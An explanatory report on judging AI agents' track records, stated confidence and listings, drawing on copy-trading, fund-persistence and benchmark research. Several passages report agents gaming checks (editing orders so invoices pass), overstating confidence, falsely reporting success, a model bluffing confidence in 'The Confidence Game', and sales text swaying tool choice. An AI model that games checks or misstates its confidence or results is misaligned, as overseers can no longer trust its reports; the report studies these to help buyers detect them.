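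A's operator may have done nothing wrong, since customers often start a new agent on simple work. But an operator who wants a mix like A's can get it by, for example, charging more for difficult invoices, describing the service narrowly or declining jobs after a quick look. If the marketplace counts only completed jobs, the declined ones don't appear in the success rate.

Declining a job can also be the right decision. An agent that passes an unreadable invoice to a person is more useful than one that guesses, as long as the firm knows how often it does so. Suppose customers offer an agent 100 invoices. It declines 30 and succeeds on 68 of the other 70. Its success rate on the invoices it accepted is 97%, but its customers' staff still have to process 30 invoices and correct two. The firm should therefore ask how many jobs each agent was offered, accepted and completed.

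### Tests that an agent has seen before

Giving every agent the same test removes the problem of easy jobs, but only if no agent has seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified was once the best-known test of AI programming. It gives a model a description of a problem in a real open-source project, then runs the project's automated tests on the model's solution. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the automated tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

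These two faults can make each other worse. Suppose ten of a benchmark's 100 problems have tests that accept only the project's exact original solution. A strong model that has never seen the problems solves 90% of the other 90 and scores 81. A weaker model remembers 20 solutions from training, including those to the ten faulty problems, and solves 80% of the remaining 80, so it scores 84. The weaker model ranks higher because it remembers the only solutions that the faulty tests accept.

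The invoice firm's past invoices are a better test because they have probably never been public. But an operator that keeps the files from the first trial could tune its agent to them before the next. If the firm repeats the trial every month to detect changes, it should keep the correct answers to itself and replace some of the invoices each time. It can also compare an agent's results on old and new invoices of similar difficulty. Much better results on the old ones would suggest that the agent has learned them.

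### Work that passes the check without meeting the need

An agent may also satisfy the check without doing the job properly. Suppose a marketplace counts an invoice as a success if its total matches the order in the customer's system. An agent that can edit orders could change the order to match an invoice that is too high. The invoice would pass the check, and the customer would overpay. Even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone, its operator could end up selecting for this behavior by keeping whichever version passes the most checks.

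A rating based on a lack of complaints has a similar weakness. Customers complain quickly about a missed payment, because the supplier chases them for it. They may not notice an overpayment for months, if ever. An agent that approves every doubtful invoice could therefore get better ratings than one that stops to ask questions.

The simplest protection is to keep the agent from changing whatever the firm checks its work against. In this case, the agent should have read-only access to orders. Staff will probably look at the failures anyway, so the firm can also have an accountant redo a random sample of the jobs that passed. If 10% of those jobs are actually wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

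The firm should test the eight finalists on 50 easy and 50 hard invoices, the same mix as in its own work, and have the accountant prepare the correct answers in advance. Agent A would then process 50 hard invoices, compared with two in its whole checked record.

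## Weighing what an agent says about itself

The operators of agents A and B have each written a listing that describes what their agent can do. Each agent can also state how likely its answer is to be right for each invoice. This stated confidence could supplement the track record because it applies to a specific invoice. But an operator earns more when users think well of its agent, so the firm has to decide how much to believe the listings and the stated confidence.

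### Comments that attract followers

Many copy-trading platforms let leaders post comments next to their results. In *Do Individual Investors Trade on Investment-related Internet Postings?*, Ammann and Schaub (2020) studied a large European platform in 2013 and 2014. Their data cover 2,161 portfolios, 29,204 comments and about €234 million of followers' transactions. They compared each portfolio's inflows on the day after a comment with those on other days, controlling for recent returns and for trends across the platform.

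On the day after a comment, followers' net investment was 6.0% above the portfolio's average. New investments rose by 11.6% and withdrawals by 4.1%, so some followers apparently read the comment and left. Net investment stayed higher for about three weeks. These percentages are rough because followers made only 43,676 transactions over 475,288 portfolio-days. Nobody moved any money on more than 90% of those days, and a percentage change from zero has no clear meaning. In a comparison that matched days with comments to similar days without them, new investment still rose, but the one-day rise in net investment was no longer statistically significant.

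An experiment gives better evidence that the comments themselves attract people. Researchers showed 800 people two similar profile pages and added a comment to one of them at random. For half the participants, the comment said only that the trader expected above-average returns, and for the other half, below-average returns. When the comment was positive, 54.3% chose the trader whose page included it, compared with 37.5% when it was negative.

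The comments did not help followers find better portfolios. Neither posting a comment nor its tone predicted later returns after adjustment for the market and three other standard factors. Over the two years, money followers invested the day after a comment earned 1.3%, money they invested on other days earned 6.5%, and an index of European shares gained 25.1%. The two groups of investments had about the same risk-adjusted performance, so comments probably didn't make the choices much worse either. Traders were more likely to post after good results, and they used three times as many positive words as negative ones, so many comments may have repeated good news already visible in the record.

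Ammann and Schaub cite three earlier studies in which online opinions did predict returns, including one on ideas that fund managers shared. Those opinions were mostly about particular investments rather than the writer's own portfolio, which may explain the difference.

### What wins followers and what keeps them

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Social trading, communication, and networks*, used eToro data to study the decision to start copying a leader separately from the decision to continue. They sampled about 1,050 investors in each month of 2017. The table converts some of their coefficients into approximate changes in the odds.

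| Difference between two leaders | Odds of gaining a follower | Odds of keeping a follower |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many posts | +3% | +1% |
| Twice as many likes per post | +45% | +4% |
| Comments from others have 10 points more positive words | +15% | +7% |
| Comments from others have 10 points more negative words | −32% | −18% |

For a typical difference between leaders, praise and criticism had about the same effect on gaining followers. The researchers conclude that criticism matters more, and each percentage point of negative words did have a larger effect than a point of positive words, but the share of negative words varied much less from leader to leader.

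Leaders who had written a biography had about 20 times the odds of gaining a given follower. In a second model, which accounted for differences in leaders' visibility, this fell to about four times, and the effect of a profile picture changed from positive to negative. Presentation seems to matter, but we can't tell how much from these data. Neither a biography nor a picture had a clear effect on whether followers stayed. Higher profits helped leaders both gain and keep followers. Deng and colleagues did not test whether leaders with popular posts went on to earn more for the people who copied them. Their data also come from a rising market.

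Kromidha and Li (2019) studied 250 top traders on another platform, Ayondo, in *Determinants of leadership in online social trading*. They found that traders' credentials mattered more for attracting followers than their performance or risk did. However, the measure of credentials includes popularity as well as experience, so it captures more than how traders present themselves.

A leader's words can also contain information that followers miss. Czaja and Röder (2020), in *Self-attribution bias and overconfidence among nonprofessional traders*, searched more than 44,000 comments for signs that traders credited themselves for their gains. Traders who credited themselves went on to perform worse, yet attracted more money.

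LeCompte's *Social Trading Leader Overconfidence and Influence*, a summary of an earlier version, gives the size of both effects. The study compared how often traders used first-person and third-person pronouns, across 3,519 portfolios from June 2012 to November 2016. Over the following 360 days, self-crediting traders lost 1.14% on average, while the others gained 0.70%. The self-crediting traders' portfolios also took in 23% more new money over 90 days. These traders traded more and diversified less, which fits with overconfidence. Counting pronouns is a crude method, though, since a trader can also write "I" when admitting a mistake.

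Public praise may encourage this overconfidence. *Social recognition and investor overconfidence* (Breitmayer, Mensmann and Pelster, 2018) studied 21,694 investors whose decisions had won recognition from other users, and found that they made 29 extra trades on average in the month after they were first recognized. Confidence attracts money elsewhere too. *Essays on Behavioral Finance in the Digital Age*, a dissertation that includes the study of self-crediting traders, also covers more than 1,000 sales of new digital currencies and found that founders who seemed sure of their ventures raised more. The dissertation treats the founders' confidence as a signal of quality, but the money raised only shows that investors were persuaded.

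### Listings that software reads

Plain praise can sway an AI assistant that compares listings, much as popularity claims can. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested praise that nobody can check, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". When a listing used several such phrases, one model chose a tool whose numeric limit was too small for the request 51% of the time, up from 16%. The phrases never led it to choose a tool with the wrong coverage. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing their data, so it needs repeating. A warning in the instructions changed the behaviour of only one model in five.

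The technical part of a listing may matter more than the praise. Many tools connect to AI models through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, under which each tool publishes a schema, a formal description of the inputs it accepts. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) varied the listings of similar tools and recorded which ones five models chose. The models tended to choose tools whose schemas had separate top-level fields, such as one each for supplier, date and amount, over tools that bundled the inputs together. Explaining the inputs also made a tool more likely to be chosen, while its name mattered less. A clear schema may well prevent mistakes, which would be a good reason to prefer it, but an operator can tidy up a schema without improving the tool. The experiment didn't run the tools, so it doesn't show whether the ones chosen more often worked better.

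*Advertising to Agents* recommends that registries show capabilities and limits in structured fields and keep sales text away from the agent that chooses. The invoice firm can do this by copying only each listing's checkable claims, such as languages, page limits and price, into its shortlist spreadsheet. Its trial can then include a few invoices that are close to the stated limits.

### When agents judge their own work

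An agent's stated confidence can be good in two ways. It is well calibrated if the jobs the agent rates at 80% succeed about 80% of the time. It discriminates well if the agent gives higher figures to jobs that succeed than to jobs that fail. An agent that says 89% for every invoice and gets 89% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the firm decide which invoices to check.

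Current agents often overestimate their chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate that chance before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work began tended to distinguish successes from failures better than estimates made after reviewing the finished work, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Agents were best calibrated when the researchers asked them to look for bugs instead of just judging whether the work was right.

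Business tasks may make the problem worse. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent used business software for managing stock and orders, and it almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right. In one case it made up a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge and wrote working code to follow it. The software returned an error for a malformed entry but accepted a bad decision. An accounting system would similarly reject an invalid supplier number but accept a valid invoice matched to the wrong order. A report of "completed successfully" may therefore mean only that the system accepted the entry.

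### The Confidence Game

These agents may simply have been wrong about themselves. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, ask what happens when an agent knows its chances but earns more by misstating them. Their model has two rounds, and in the version they tested each round works as follows:

1. The user has a task worth 1 when finished. Doing it personally always succeeds but takes effort worth 0.50, which leaves 0.50.
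2. The agent learns whether the task is easy for it, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. It then reports high or low confidence.
3. The user decides whether to delegate. Delegating costs a fee of 0.10 even if the agent fails, and this fee is the agent's only income.
4. If the user delegates, the user sees whether the agent succeeded. Otherwise nobody finds out how the agent would have done.

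Delegating an easy task is worth 0.75 on average (0.85 − 0.10), while delegating a hard one is worth only 0.05. The user therefore wants to delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones personally.

The user doesn't know how honest or how able the agent is. An honest agent always reports the truth, and a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. Able agents find 80% of tasks easy, and less able ones find 20% easy. A single event can raise the user's opinion of one trait and lower their opinion of the other. For example, a low report may suggest that the agent is honest but not very able.

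Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this game, meaning that an agent can gain by lying when the user expects honesty. Suppose the user believes that every agent tells the truth. If an agent reports high confidence and then fails, the user will put it down to bad luck, because even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty.

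How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on its reputation and its patience. Suppose the agent would lose the user's trust after one visible failure. Bluffing on a hard task earns it the fee now but has an 85% chance of losing it the next one. If the agent gives weight w to the present fee and 1 − w to the next, it does best by bluffing every time when w is greater than 0.85 × (1 − w), or above about 0.46. A more patient agent still bluffs sometimes, because if it never did, the user would forgive its failures and it could bluff without penalty. An agent whose reputation can survive a failure bluffs every time, however patient it is, so a good reputation can make an agent's confidence less reliable.

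In the model, an agent may also understate its confidence, but only when the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest. The user may then distrust bold claims and prefer agents that sound modest. A strategic agent with an easy task then reports low confidence to get the job, while one with a hard task may boast so that the user turns it down and never sees it fail.

### Testing the game on a language model

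Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, play the agent. They told it the true chance of success on each task and collected about 4,000 reports, varying its reputation and the weight on the present fee. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated how willing the user was to delegate and how strong its reputation was.

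The prompt described the model as a strategic agent and told it to maximise its fees, so the result shows what the model does under that instruction, not how often ordinary agents exaggerate. Bluffing rates also varied with the prompt's wording, ranging from 62% to 86% across other versions.

The researchers also asked the model 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, many of them more than once, without telling it its chances. When asked plainly, it stated an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. In the game, it stated 86% and got 67% right. The researchers could not identify why. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers also fell from 29 percentage points to 14, which made the model's stated confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

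Bluffing on this scale can wipe out the gain from delegating. Consider a user who has 100 tasks, half easy and half hard, and takes every report at face value. With an honest agent, the user delegates the 50 easy tasks and gains 0.25 on each compared with doing them personally, or 12.5 in total. If the agent also claims high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, the user delegates those 28 too and loses 0.45 on each, or 12.6 in total.

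Arghal and colleagues did a similar calculation over both rounds and for many mixtures of honest and strategic agents. On average, the model's reporting eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation. The researchers calculated this figure rather than measuring it with real users. About two thirds of the loss comes from the second round, where they assumed that strategic agents always claim high confidence. About 71% of the loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, because the user still couldn't tell from the reports which tasks are easy.

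They argue that the second round can represent all the later rounds of a longer relationship. But the set-up leaves out much of what a real firm can do. The user in the game thinks only about the current task, so never delegates a task just to learn about the agent. The user also can't refuse to pay for a failure, switch to a rival agent, or find out how the agent would have handled a task it didn't get. With invoices, the firm can cheaply learn how the agent would have handled a task by letting it prepare an answer that nobody acts on.

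### Scoring stated confidence

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best average score for stating its true belief. The simplest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, and lower scores are better. If an agent has a 60% chance of getting an invoice right, saying 60% gives an average score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. Saying 95% gives 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95², or 0.36.

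Suppose three agents each get 81 of the same 100 invoices right but state their confidence differently.

| Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95% on every invoice | 0.174 |
| 81% on every invoice | 0.154 |
| 95% on 60 invoices (57 right) and 60% on 40 (24 right) | 0.125 |

The third agent has the same success rate as the others, but it is the most useful because the firm can have staff check the 40 doubtful invoices and accept the other 60, which contain three errors.

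Even under a good scoring rule, an agent may gain by lying if its forecast also decides whether it gets the work. Arghal and colleagues cite several papers on this problem. Suppose the firm gives an agent only the invoices it rates at 90% or above and pays 40 cents for each. An agent with an 80% chance can win the job by claiming 90%, which worsens its average Brier score by only 0.01 (0.1²). To cancel out the 40 cents, the firm would have to deduct $40 times the score, which averages $6.40 for an honest 80% forecast, and no operator would accept that. The firm should therefore use the scores to decide how much to believe an agent, not how much to pay it.

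The firm should score every stated confidence against the outcome. In the trial, it can do this for all 100 invoices because each agent attempts them all. Later, when the firm starts sending low-confidence invoices to its staff, it no longer sees how the agent would have done on them. It should therefore have the agent attempt a random sample of the jobs it advised against, and score those too.

Suppose that in one month an agent gives itself a 95% chance of handling each of 600 invoices correctly, and it gets 570 right. It gives itself a 30% chance on each of another 400 and recommends that staff handle them. Its Brier score on the 600 alone is an excellent 0.048. The firm also has the agent process 40 of the 400, chosen at random, but pays nothing based on its answers. Each of these 40 counts ten times in the score because it represents ten invoices.

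If the agent gets 12 of the 40 right, its 30% estimate was accurate, and its score for the month is 0.11. The score is higher than 0.048 only because these invoices are harder to predict, so the firm should compare agents on the same jobs. If it gets 34 right, the score is 0.20, and the agent has been turning away jobs it can usually do. Its operator may be protecting a success rate that counts only accepted jobs.

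The firm can then replace the agent's confidence figures with the accuracy it has measured. If only 80% of the invoices that an agent rates at 95% are right, the firm should read "95%" from that agent as 80%. It should measure again when the operator changes the model.

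## Estimating future performance from past results

The invoice firm has checked both agents' records and sorted the jobs into easy and hard ones. It now needs to forecast how each agent would do on the firm's own invoices. The more good results tend to last, the more closely the forecast should follow the record. Good results usually persist only weakly among traders and fund managers. They should persist more among invoice agents, but not enough for the firm to assume that an agent with 39 successes in 40 jobs will keep succeeding at that rate.

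### Two measures of persistence

Rank correlation compares the order of the same traders in two periods:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of traders and d is the number of places each one moved. The result, ρ, is 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if it reverses, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. If the top two of four traders swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

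The second measure is how traders who once ranked at the top performed afterwards. Followers may care more about this measure, because few people copy a trader from the middle of a ranking. If results were pure luck and nobody quit, a quarter of the traders in the top quarter would be there again in the next period.

### What became of past winners

Choosing traders by their past returns has worked badly on social trading platforms. *To follow or not to follow* (Dorfleitner, Fischer and colleagues, 2018) compared several rules for choosing whom to follow. Choosing the traders with the highest accumulated returns led to heavy losses. Choosing by Sharpe ratio gave better results, but only more sophisticated rules that accounted for the risks in traders' portfolios made money. After trading costs, even those rules earned nothing beyond what the market and three well-known patterns in share returns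 would explain. Traders with more followers did no better than others. *When Influence Misleads* found no sign that eToro traders' recent results predicted their later ones.

Following an average leader is a poor alternative. In *Benefits from social trading?*, Oehler, Horn and Wendt studied 1,084 wikifolio certificates issued in 2012 and 2013 and found that the certificates did not beat the market on average.

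Mutual funds have longer records. The classic study, Mark Carhart's *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), found that one year's best funds tended to do well the next year too. This was mostly because they happened to hold shares that had risen over the past year, and such shares often keep rising for a while. Differences in costs explained much of the rest. After accounting for both, the only clear persistence was among the worst funds, which kept doing badly.

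The newest figures, from *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, are even less encouraging. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues sorted American share funds into four equal groups by their returns from 2016 to 2020, then tracked them from 2021 to 2025. The table leaves out funds that finished in the middle two groups.

| Place in 2016–2020 | Top quarter in 2021–2025 | Bottom quarter in 2021–2025 | Merged or closed | Changed style |
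|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 12% | 31% | 10% | 22% |
| Second quarter | 21% | 14% | 12% | 28% |
| Third quarter | 13% | 9% | 12% | 31% |
| Bottom quarter | 12% | 5% | 23% | 27% |

Funds from the top quarter were no more likely than funds from the bottom quarter to finish at the top, and they were almost six times as likely to finish at the bottom. A bad record did predict closures and mergers, which were more than twice as common among the worst funds as among the best.

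Ganti and colleagues report that 30% of the funds in the top half stayed there, and say that chance alone would give 50%. That comparison is too harsh, because 36% of the funds had closed, merged or changed style and could not repeat. Among the remaining funds, 47% stayed in the top half, which is close to what chance would give. S&P Global's *Europe Persistence Scorecard* reports 16% for global share funds, which may be too low for the same reason.

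Over shorter periods, good records sometimes last. Of the large-company funds in the top quarter in 2023, 29% stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, compared with about 6% expected by chance. But of the 164 large-company funds in the top quarter in 2021, none was still there in 2023. Rankings can even reverse. Among large-company funds in the bottom quarter for 2020–2022, 49% reached the top quarter for 2023–2025, compared with 6% of those that had been in the top quarter. Luck would shuffle the rankings rather than reverse them, so a likelier explanation is that funds with similar styles rise and fall together, and different styles did well in the two periods. A fund's three good years may therefore all come from a single bet on one style.

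### Traders whose results did persist

Researchers have found that performance persists among some frequent traders. *Public Trader Identity* (2026) scored accounts on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid by how prices moved after their trades. Scores from the first ten days of July had a rank correlation of 0.52 with scores from the next ten, among accounts with enough orders in both periods. The best tenth stayed far ahead, while the worst tenth's scores moved towards zero.

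*Intraday Forecasting Ability and Liquidity Provision of Institutional Traders* (2026) reports something similar for professional traders in two stocks. Those whose trades anticipated price moves in the first period still did so in the last three days of the data, but only up to two minutes ahead.

A follower may not be able to use either kind of skill. Part of a trader's edge on Hyperliquid may come from seeing a price change on another exchange and trading before the price on Hyperliquid adjusts. The price may have adjusted by the time a follower's copy of the trade goes through.

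*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a statistical test that separates skilled accounts from lucky ones on Polymarket, a prediction market. Of the accounts that the test classified as skilled on one set of events, 44% were also classified as skilled on another set, compared with roughly 10% in published studies of fund managers. Skilled accounts and market makers together are under 3.5% of all accounts, so 44% is far above chance. However, the researchers drew the second set of events at random rather than from a later period, so the result doesn't show that the skill would survive a change in the market. Accounts that the test classified as lucky made 69% of the platform's gains, so a ranking by profit would reflect a lot of luck.

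### Why good records fade

A score can be split into two parts:

observed score = ability + noise

If the noise in one period has nothing to do with ability or with the noise in the next, the expected correlation between two periods of equal length is

variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of noise)

Suppose traders' true abilities typically differ by 2 percentage points a year, while luck typically moves each year's return by 15 points. The correlation between traders' returns in one year and the next is then 4/(4 + 225), or about 0.02. These traders do differ in skill, but a one-year leaderboard hardly shows it. Comparing average returns in one decade with those in the next would raise the correlation to only about 0.15.

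Counting every trade separately makes a record look less noisy than it is. In simulations for *Beyond Profit Rankings*, when a test ignored the links between events, 12.5% to 39.4% of the accounts it labeled skilled had no skill, depending on the settings. When the test allowed for those links, the figure was 0.4% to 0.6%. Invoices can be linked too. Thirty invoices from one supplier with the same layout are closer to one observation than to 30, so the firm should ask how many suppliers an agent's record covers.

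Popularity can also reduce a leader's returns. *What Drives Investment Flows into Social Trading Portfolios?* studied more than 5,300 portfolios and found that higher past returns attracted more money almost only among the best performers, and that investors did not adjust those returns for risk. Suppose a leader can earn at most $5,000 a month from small pricing errors. That is a 5% monthly return on $100,000. If it attracts followers who bring the total to $1 million, the return falls to 0.5%, even though the leader is as skilled as before.

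### Are AI agents any different?

AI trading agents face the same noise as human traders. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran four agents on live prices in August and September 2025, each with five models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each agent made one decision a day on each of two shares and two cryptocurrencies. The table shows each agent's two-month returns when it followed the majority vote of its five versions.

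| | Tesla | BioMarin | Bitcoin | Ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvestorAgent | 29.1% | −5.5% | −2.2% | −2.0% |
| TradeAgent | −0.4% | 1.2% | −7.3% | −9.9% |
| HedgeFundAgent | −29.2% | 23.7% | −9.1% | 39.7% |
| DeepFundAgent | 8.6% | 9.5% | −0.5% | 4.9% |
| Buying and holding | 46.9% | −6.9% | 0.7% | 18.6% |

HedgeFundAgent had the best result on Ether and the worst on Tesla. The rank correlation between the agents' results on Tesla and BioMarin is −0.8, though with only four agents this can easily happen by chance. The agents in this table beat buying and holding in only five of 16 cases, although Qian and colleagues conclude that such agents do so consistently.

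The contest also raises the question of whether a track record belongs to an agent's design, its model, or the two together. Qian and colleagues found that an agent's design mattered more than its model. HedgeFundAgent fits this finding, since it earned the same return with all five models, so its five entries amount to one set of bets. TradeAgent fits less well. On Tesla it lost 38.7% with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a follower who knew only the design could not have predicted which result to expect.

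Invoice work has far less noise. Luck moves a score by about 5.1 percentage points over 40 jobs and 1.6 over 400. If the agents' true success rates typically differ by 5 points, the expected correlation between two periods is 0.49 with 40 jobs in each and 0.90 with 400. These figures assume that the agent and the mix of jobs stay the same. If they do, B's record is a good guide to its next 400 jobs, but luck accounts for about half of the variation among records as short as A's.

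### From benchmark scores to the user's own work

A benchmark can give every model the same tasks, which reduces the effect of luck, but those tasks usually differ from the user's. The research group Epoch AI compared models' results on its benchmark index, which combines many tests, with their results on work that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models roughly tied on the index, but on Epoch's work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Neither met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

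Models that tie on the index sometimes tie on the real work too. A month earlier, the two models' predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, scored 166 and 164 on the index (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*) and tied at 65% on the real work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). So the index gives some indication of how the models will do at Epoch, but it can be far off. Epoch's results may also be a poor guide for a firm with different work, since they cover only a handful of task types.

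Hong and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. Real work also requires the model to find out what the task involves. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The models did better on clearly defined tasks.

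Averages can also hide how well an agent does the work a user needs. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the overall index but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different benchmark, ranks GPT-6 Astra's successor first overall but calls it bad at software engineering.

The firm should also check what a score measures. Epoch's 65% is the share of requirements that the work met, but Hong and colleagues say that every one of those tasks would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it. Similarly, an agent that reads each of an invoice's ten fields correctly 98% of the time gets the whole invoice right only 82% of the time, if the errors are independent.

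### Combining the record with what is normal

Because a very high score usually includes some good luck, the firm should apply shrinkage to both agents' scores. For success rates, a simple version uses the beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate:

estimated success rate = (prior successes + observed successes) / (prior jobs + observed jobs)

The prior is the success rate the firm would expect of an agent before seeing its record, expressed as the results of a number of imaginary earlier jobs. Suppose comparable agents succeed on 95% of easy jobs and 75% of hard ones. The firm gives the rate for easy jobs the weight of 50 jobs and the rate for hard jobs the weight of 20.

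The prior's weights depend on how much agents differ. For easy jobs, a weight of 50 jobs at an average of 95% means that agents' true success rates typically lie within about 3 percentage points of that average. For hard jobs, a weight of 20 jobs at an average of 75% means they typically lie within about 9 points. If agents differed less, the average would predict each agent's success rate better, so the prior should have more weight.

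| | Easy jobs | Hard jobs | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 47.5 of 50 (95%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 85.0% |
| Agent A | 85.5 of 88 (97.2%) | 16 of 22 (72.7%) | 84.9% |
| Agent B | 338.5 of 350 (96.7%) | 96 of 120 (80%) | 88.4% |

A's overall success rate is higher than B's on the marketplace (98.3% to 93%) and after the firm's checks (97.5% to 93%). But on the firm's mix of invoices, B's estimated success rate is higher, at about 88% to A's 85%. A's two hard jobs make up only 2/22, or 9%, of its estimate for hard jobs, while B's 100 make up 83% of its estimate, with the prior supplying the rest in each case.

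Shrinkage also keeps A's single failure on a hard job from counting too heavily. Without it, that failure would put A's forecast at 75%, 14 points behind B. With it, the gap is about 3.4 points, and there is roughly a three-in-four chance that B is the better agent for this work. The firm would have reason to prefer B if it had to choose today, but B's lead is too uncertain to justify skipping a test of A.

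### How much the prior matters

The firm can estimate its prior from every agent in the market that has done similar jobs, including those that have since closed. This is better than averaging the eight finalists, which would make the prior too high because the firm picked them partly for their good scores. The estimate will still be uncertain, so the firm should try several values. In the table, only the prior for hard jobs changes.

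| Prior for hard jobs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 jobs at 65% | 80.4% | 87.5% |
| 5 jobs at 75% | 82.5% | 88.7% |
| 20 jobs at 75% | 84.9% | 88.4% |
| 100 jobs at 75% | 85.8% | 87.4% |
| 20 jobs at 85% | 89.5% | 89.2% |

B's estimate hardly changes, while A's varies by 9 points. If the prior has a weight of 20 jobs, A's estimate exceeds B's once the firm believes that a typical agent succeeds on more than about 84% of hard jobs. B succeeded on 81%, so under that prior B is a below-average agent with a long record, and the firm would do slightly better to choose A, even though it knows less about A.

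Running the trial, which includes 50 hard invoices, is more useful than arguing over the prior. Before the trial, moving the prior from 65% to 85% raises A's estimated success rate on hard jobs from 64% to 82%. If A then got 43 of the 50 right, the same change in the prior would raise the estimate only from 79% to 85%.

### Giving old results less weight

The formula treats a job from two years ago like one from last week, but the agent may have changed in between. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* describes a model that returned under the same name with a new security filter, which sent some coding requests to a weaker model. Its score on Mercor's software engineering test fell by about 10 points from its June debut. Nearly all of the loss was in finding faults in running systems, where its score dropped from 70% to 50%. Its score on professional-services tasks hardly changed,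 going from 43.6% to 43.3%. The June results were therefore still a good guide for users with professional-services tasks, but not for those who needed to find faults in running systems.

A forgetting factor is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of old results. Each month, the firm multiplies its running totals of jobs and successes by the factor and then adds the new month's results:

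jobs = factor × old jobs + new jobs

successes = factor × old successes + new successes

The firm then puts these totals into the beta formula, leaving the prior at full weight. With a factor of 0.9, a job counts as 0.9 of a job after one month and 0.28 after a year, and the total never exceeds ten months' worth of jobs.

With a lower factor, the estimate reflects changes sooner but averages over fewer jobs. Say an agent does 20 hard jobs a month. It succeeded on 80% of them for 21 months, and then an update cut its true rate to 70%. The table shows the estimate three months later, leaving out the prior to keep the arithmetic simple.

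| Monthly factor | Average estimate (true rate 70%) | Typical error from luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 79% | 1.9 points |
| 0.9 | 77% | 2.4 points |
| 0.5 | 71% | 5.9 points |

The factor of 0.5 does best here, despite the extra noise. If the agent had not changed, this factor would have brought no benefit and made the estimate nearly three times as noisy as with no forgetting. The right factor therefore depends on how often agents change and how many jobs they do. A low factor leaves enough data for a reliable estimate when an agent does thousands of jobs a month, but not when it has only A's 40 jobs.

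When the firm knows the date of a change, it can discount the jobs before that date and count later jobs in full. Suppose B's operator replaced the model last week. If the firm counts each earlier job as half a job, its estimate for B on the mixed work is 87.9%. If it counts each as a tenth, the estimate is 86.4%. If it ignores them all, the estimate returns to the prior of 85.0%, the same as A's, and the firm would need the trial to tell the two agents apart.

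## Deciding how much to delegate and when to stop

On the firm's mix of invoices, agent B has an estimated success rate of 88.4% and agent A 84.9%. Whether either rate is good enough depends on what a success saves and what a failure costs. Suppose that giving an invoice to an agent saves $4 of staff time after the agent's fee, and that each failure costs $30 to put right. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the firm's average gain per invoice in dollars is

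4 − 30 × (1 − p)

The firm breaks even when p is 1 − 4/30, or 86.7%. On mixed work, the firm gains 51 cents per invoice with B and loses 52 cents with A. But it can choose to hand over only some kinds of invoice. The table shows the expected gain from 1,000 invoices, half of them easy.

| Work handed over | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 invoices | −$517 | $507 |
| Only the 500 hard ones | −$2,091 | −$1,000 |
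| Only the 500 easy ones | $1,574 | $1,507 |

Delegating only the easy invoices earns about three times as much as giving everything to B, and it makes the two agents almost equal. Staff would have to sort the invoices first, which is worth doing with B if sorting costs less than $1 per invoice. This plan is also safer if the estimates are wrong. There is about an 18% chance that B's true success rate on mixed work is below break-even, but on easy invoices both agents' estimated success rates are about 10 points above break-even.

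### Why a follower earns less than the leader

The firm gets whatever result its agent produces, but a follower in copy trading rarely gets the leader's return. *Copy Trading Fees and Profit Sharing Explained*, a guide from the crypto exchange BitMEX, gives four reasons: the leader's share of profits, trading fees, slippage (trading at a worse price than expected) and funding payments, which can lower or raise the follower's return depending on the direction of the bet.

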